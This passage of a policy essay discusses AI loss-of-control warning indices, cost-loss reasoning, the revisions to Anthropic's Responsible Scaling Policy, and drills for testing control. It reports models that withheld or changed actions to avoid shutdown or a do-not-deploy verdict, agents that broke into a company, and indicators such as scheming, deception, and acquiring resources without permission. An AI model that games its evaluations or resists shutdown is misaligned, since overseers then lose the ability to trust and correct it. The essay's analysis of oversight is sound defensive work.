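Others expect something far worse soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months if capabilities kept accelerating without enough safeguards. Kokotajlo wrote in November that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, seemed to be coming in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. According to Mother Jones, even most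 people in the AI safety community think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

Sceptics object that recent gains have depended on huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. They add that models do better on tests than in real work, as Naam argues, and that AI that is good at AI research may still not improve itself explosively. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* also reports a common suspicion that company leaders issue these warnings to advertise their products or win favourable regulation. That suspicion is reasonable about chief executives, but less so about the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and then accused it of gambling with people's lives.

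The objections about money and tests are the strongest, and they count against confident predictions of dates. They offer less reassurance about control, because people can lose control of an AI system for a few days even if it isn't good at most jobs. In October, OpenAI's agents could complete fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, yet less capable agents had already broken into another company in July.

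Cotra takes the danger much more seriously than Naam, but both want companies to publish more data. The argument has mostly been about how fast AI is improving. Records of how often staff ordered an agent to stop, how long it took to stop, and what it did in the meantime would be more direct evidence of control.

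## Whether to act when an index crosses its threshold

People often act sensibly on weak warnings. A council may grit its roads when forecasters give a 20% chance of ice, because gritting costs far less than the crashes it might prevent. A minister whose index has crossed its threshold can likewise decide how to respond without first establishing whether people have lost control.

### The cost-loss rule

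Meteorologists have a simple rule for such decisions. Take the precaution if

C / L < p

C is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss it would prevent if one is coming, and p is the probability of a loss given the alarm.

In the earlier example of a national grid, the looser threshold gave a warning before 80% of losses of control, but only 14% of its alarms were followed by one. Suppose losing control of this grid would cost £20 billion. After an alarm, the minister could pay for extra control-room staff for a year, which would halve the chance of losing control. Or she could switch off the automated controls and ration electricity for a year, which would prevent the loss of control.

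| | Extra staff | Switch-off and rationing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | £0.5 billion | £8 billion |
| Loss averted if one is coming (L) | £10 billion | £20 billion |
| C / L | 5% | 40% |
| Worth doing at p = 14%? | Yes | No |

The same weak signal justifies the cheap precaution and not the drastic one.

In a year without an alarm, the chance of a loss is 4 in 886, or about 0.5%. A measure with a ratio below 0.5% is worth taking every year, and one with a ratio above 14% isn't worth taking even after an alarm. The index helps the minister decide only on measures with ratios in between, such as the extra staff.

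She also has to accept that the spending will usually seem wasted. Over 1,000 years, governments following this rule would hire the extra staff 114 times, at a cost of £57 billion, and avert losses of £160 billion. In 98 of those 114 years, no loss would have occurred even without the extra staff.

Nobody knows p, the probability of a loss, for a civilisation-wide index. A government can still work out how likely a loss would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) argue in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, that the worst case should be a security priority even if its probability is only 5%. By the cost-loss rule, a 5% probability justifies any measure that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it averts.

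If that loss is human extinction, almost every measure passes, even at far lower probabilities. The rule then gives little guidance, because drastic measures can carry catastrophic risks of their own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anyone who shares that concern would need to include that risk in C.

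### The case for a set line

The minister could decide what to do each time the index crosses its threshold, or her government could agree beforehand to act whenever it does. The argument for agreeing beforehand assumes that once a collapse happens, it is too late to respond.

Small failures often come before large ones, though, and people can learn from them. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the Hugging Face break-in raised questions about whether the industry was moving too fast. But a large failure can also come without a small one first. The premise is sound, but it only supports acting on some earlier sign, which needn't be an index.

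The next premise is that agreeing on a threshold in advance limits excuses and delay. Once the index crosses the threshold, whoever would pay for the response has a reason to question the evidence. Agreeing on a response is easier while the danger is still distant. However, the people who set a threshold can usually agree to change it, and sometimes they should, because they have learned something since they set it.

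A rough public number can help people coordinate, because its exact value matters less than everyone being able to see it. A driver who slows down alone in fog may get hit from behind, but a sign showing 60 km/h lets everyone slow down together.

Experiments published in 2012 by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg suggest that a threshold coordinates people poorly when its location is uncertain. Players could each contribute to a common fund, and all of them lost money if the total fell short of a threshold. Groups usually reached the threshold when they knew exactly where it was, and usually failed when they knew only a range. The point at which people lose control of a system is also uncertain in most cases. A precise index threshold might still coordinate people, but only while they trust it, and they may stop trusting it when they learn how much the experts disagree.

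### Four objections and their replies

Goodhart's law applies to any index with a fixed threshold, because people may start to manage the number instead of the risk. England's ambulance services once had a target of reaching most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that some services had altered their records to make slower responses appear to be within the limit.

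An index of control would create similar temptations. A power company scored on how quickly it can restart a substation could rehearse at one substation with its best crew. Its score might rise from 4 to 9 while the rest of the grid remained just as hard to restart.

AI systems may also influence their own scores. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models withheld or changed actions when they inferred that those actions would lead to shutdown or a "do-not-deploy" verdict. Independent testers can make this harder by varying their tests without notice, but they can't rule it out.

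An index below its threshold can also reassure people falsely. With the stricter threshold in the grid example, half of all losses come without an alarm. The chance of a loss in a year without an alarm is about 1%, compared with 2% overall. If a minister takes the lack of an alarm to mean the grid is safe and cancels a precaution that was halving the risk, the risk doubles to about 2%, the same as the overall rate. The makers of an index can reduce this danger by publishing the estimated risk when the index is below its threshold, instead of a "safe" signal.

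Deadlines cause a different problem. In 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require deep cuts in emissions by 2030, and campaigners turned this into a claim that the world had 12 years left. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues criticised such rhetoric in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). If the date passes without a visible disaster, some people will decide that the scientists raised a false alarm, and others that it is too late to do anything. Both groups may stop trying, although preventing further warming would still reduce the harm.

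An index that displays a single year, as the Apocalypse Clock does, can prompt the same reactions. Its makers can at least state which goal people could no longer achieve after that year and what they could still save.

The last objection is that if the index threshold marks the point of no return, nobody can prevent the loss after a crossing. In the cost-loss rule, L then covers only the damage people can still limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by the second-highest level of their own warning scale, dangerous systems may already be widely used and people may have too little time to contain them.

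The main reply is to put the line well before the estimated boundary:

line = lowest plausible boundary − (fastest yearly rise × years needed to respond)

Suppose people lose control somewhere between 75 and 85 on an index of danger, the index can rise by 3 points a year, and a response takes 4 years. The threshold should be 75 − 12 = 63 to leave time to respond. But the index will cross 63 more often without a loss following. The probability of loss after a crossing (p) will therefore be lower, and only cheaper measures will be worth taking there. Hospitals that use NEWS2 handle this by setting one threshold for an urgent response and a higher one for a critical care team.

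It also requires some idea of where the boundary is. Anthropic once set a fixed sixfold buffer in its tests for dangerous capabilities. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic replaced the buffer with more general requirements in October 2024 because the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

### Did Anthropic's lines hold?

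The history of that policy is a useful test of whether agreed thresholds limit excuses. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. It contained *if-then commitments*: if a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. The company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which meant pausing if it couldn't provide them.

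The policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025, the company activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it has introduced safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

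On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating the safeguards, Anthropic slightly weakened the security standard it was about to meet by removing protection against sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main threat came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may be right, but weakening the standard so soon before meeting it casts some doubt on whether the policy constrains the company.

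Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its leading competitors can make such a case and Anthropic can't yet.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly hadn't happened.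 A single company might also be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. A RAND report called its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic argued mainly that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

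This argument depends on how much a lone pause would raise the risk from other developers. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. If one developer stops and the other risks stay the same, the chance falls to 34%. A lone pause therefore lowers the total risk unless it raises the other four developers' individual risks from 10% to more than about 12.3%. Anthropic's research and example might well keep the other developers' risks down by that much, but the company hasn't shown that they do, and it has a strong commercial reason to believe it.

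Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that people should hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment.

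Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of lying, but it also means those commitments were never firm.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that events had proved him right to call Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy empty. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* then asked where he had said so in advance. That is also the right question to ask anyone who claims that an index predicted a failure.

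A better argument for dropping the pledge comes from Goodhart's law. If crossing a threshold has serious consequences, the people measuring the index have a reason not to find a crossing. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that declaring a higher threshold crossed would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare it, which could have given a misleading picture of the risk. Removing the consequences makes it easier to report a crossing honestly, but also removes much of the reason for having a threshold.

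Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in April and July, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May, according to the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In February, a model would have crossed the research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By July, Anthropic did not count the threshold as crossed if the overall pace of progress stayed constant, even if that pace would have been dramatically slower without AI.

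Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI doubled it back to its former level. People outside the company would see no acceleration, and under the July version the threshold wouldn't count as crossed. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace may well continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement. This is sensible if the shortage lasts, but if it ends, progress could suddenly run at twice its former pace with no warning from the threshold.

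In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to an incident. The company's share price rose by about 7% after the announcement, although Amodei called the delays costly. So a company can pause without a threshold crossing to force it, but nobody can rely on such a pause because the company decides when it starts and ends.

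Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay could grow over time. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days when a new model is significantly more powerful. A waiting period is a promising type of threshold because a number of days is much easier to check than a level of capability, though somebody still has to decide which models count as significantly more powerful.

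Anthropic kept to its thresholds when the required safeguards were affordable and relaxed them before it reached the expensive ones. This is a single, voluntary case in which the same company set the thresholds, took the measurements and decided what followed. The 2026 policy recommends that outside bodies judge whether a developer has made an adequate case for safety. Thresholds that a regulator enforces might hold better, but companies would then put more effort into influencing where the regulator sets them.

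### Profiles instead of totals

Governments could also replace the single number with a profile that scores each system separately and gives each its own trigger and response. A good score for payments then couldn't offset a bad one for the grid. If hospitals fell below their threshold, the government could train hospital staff to work without AI, with no need to ration electricity.

More triggers mean more false alarms, but each false alarm costs less. The cost-loss rule applies to each system separately, so a cheap precaution for the water supply can have an earlier trigger than an expensive one for banks. Anthropic's policy is such a profile, with separate thresholds for known and novel biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

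A profile is harder to explain to the public, and officials may still disagree about what to do when half the triggers have been met. It can also miss a danger that arises between systems, such as when a payment network and a power grid each rely on the other in their backup plans.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a profile of AI behaviour, borrowing a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to watch for signs of attack. They distinguish *indicators*, the behaviours to look for, from *indications*, documented cases of those behaviours. Their seven indicators are:

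- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend
- manipulating vulnerable users or operators
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but does harm elsewhere
- drifting away from its intended behaviour over time

A scale from Level 0 to Level 5 combines the indicators. A system that shows two indicators together can reach Level 3, and one that shows three or more in one case can reach Level 4. The scale has some of the same problems as a single number. Its conditions are linked by "and/or", so one harmful incident might count as Level 4 on one reading and as an isolated Level 2 case on another. The report takes no position on the current level.

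The indicators also describe what AI systems do, and only Level 5 directly describes a failure of the means of control. A scheming model on a sealed computer triggers an indicator even though people can switch it off at any time. If a hospital can no longer treat patients without a model, no indicator is triggered as long as the model behaves perfectly. The profile can help identify why people might lose control of an AI system, but someone has to check separately whether they still have control.

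### Testing control directly

Eurasia Review suggests drills that withdraw an AI system's permission halfway through a task and check independent records to see whether every process it started has stopped. Some tests should include a task that the system can finish only by exceeding its permission. A system that finishes such a task fails the test, however good the result. Testing should start again whenever the system gets a new model, a new tool or wider permissions.

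Netflix has long run software that randomly switches off its servers during working hours, so that engineers are at their desks when weaknesses appear. Essential services need a different drill, in which staff run them by hand.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a hospital's failure rate is low. If a hospital passes all of its first 30 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 passes in a row. With monthly drills, that would take one hospital 25 years, or 25 similar hospitals one year.

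Drills can also be dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of how it would cope with a power cut. Staff who know the date of a drill can prepare for it, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Surprise drills are more informative, but they cost more and put patients or customers at greater risk, so hospitals and grid companies should start with small ones.

An index can help decide when a larger drill is worth the risk. After an alarm, the minister's grid has a 14% chance of a loss of control. Suppose she orders an emergency drill that operators fail 90% of the time when a loss is coming and 10% of the time when it isn't. If they fail, the chance of a loss rises to

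0.14 × 0.9 / (0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1) = 59%

If the operators fail the drill, the chance that they have lost practical control rises above the 40% needed to justify switching off the automated controls and rationing electricity. If they pass, it falls to about 2%, and even the extra staff are no longer worth the money. These figures assume that errors in the drill and the index are independent. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, a failed drill raises the chance by much less.
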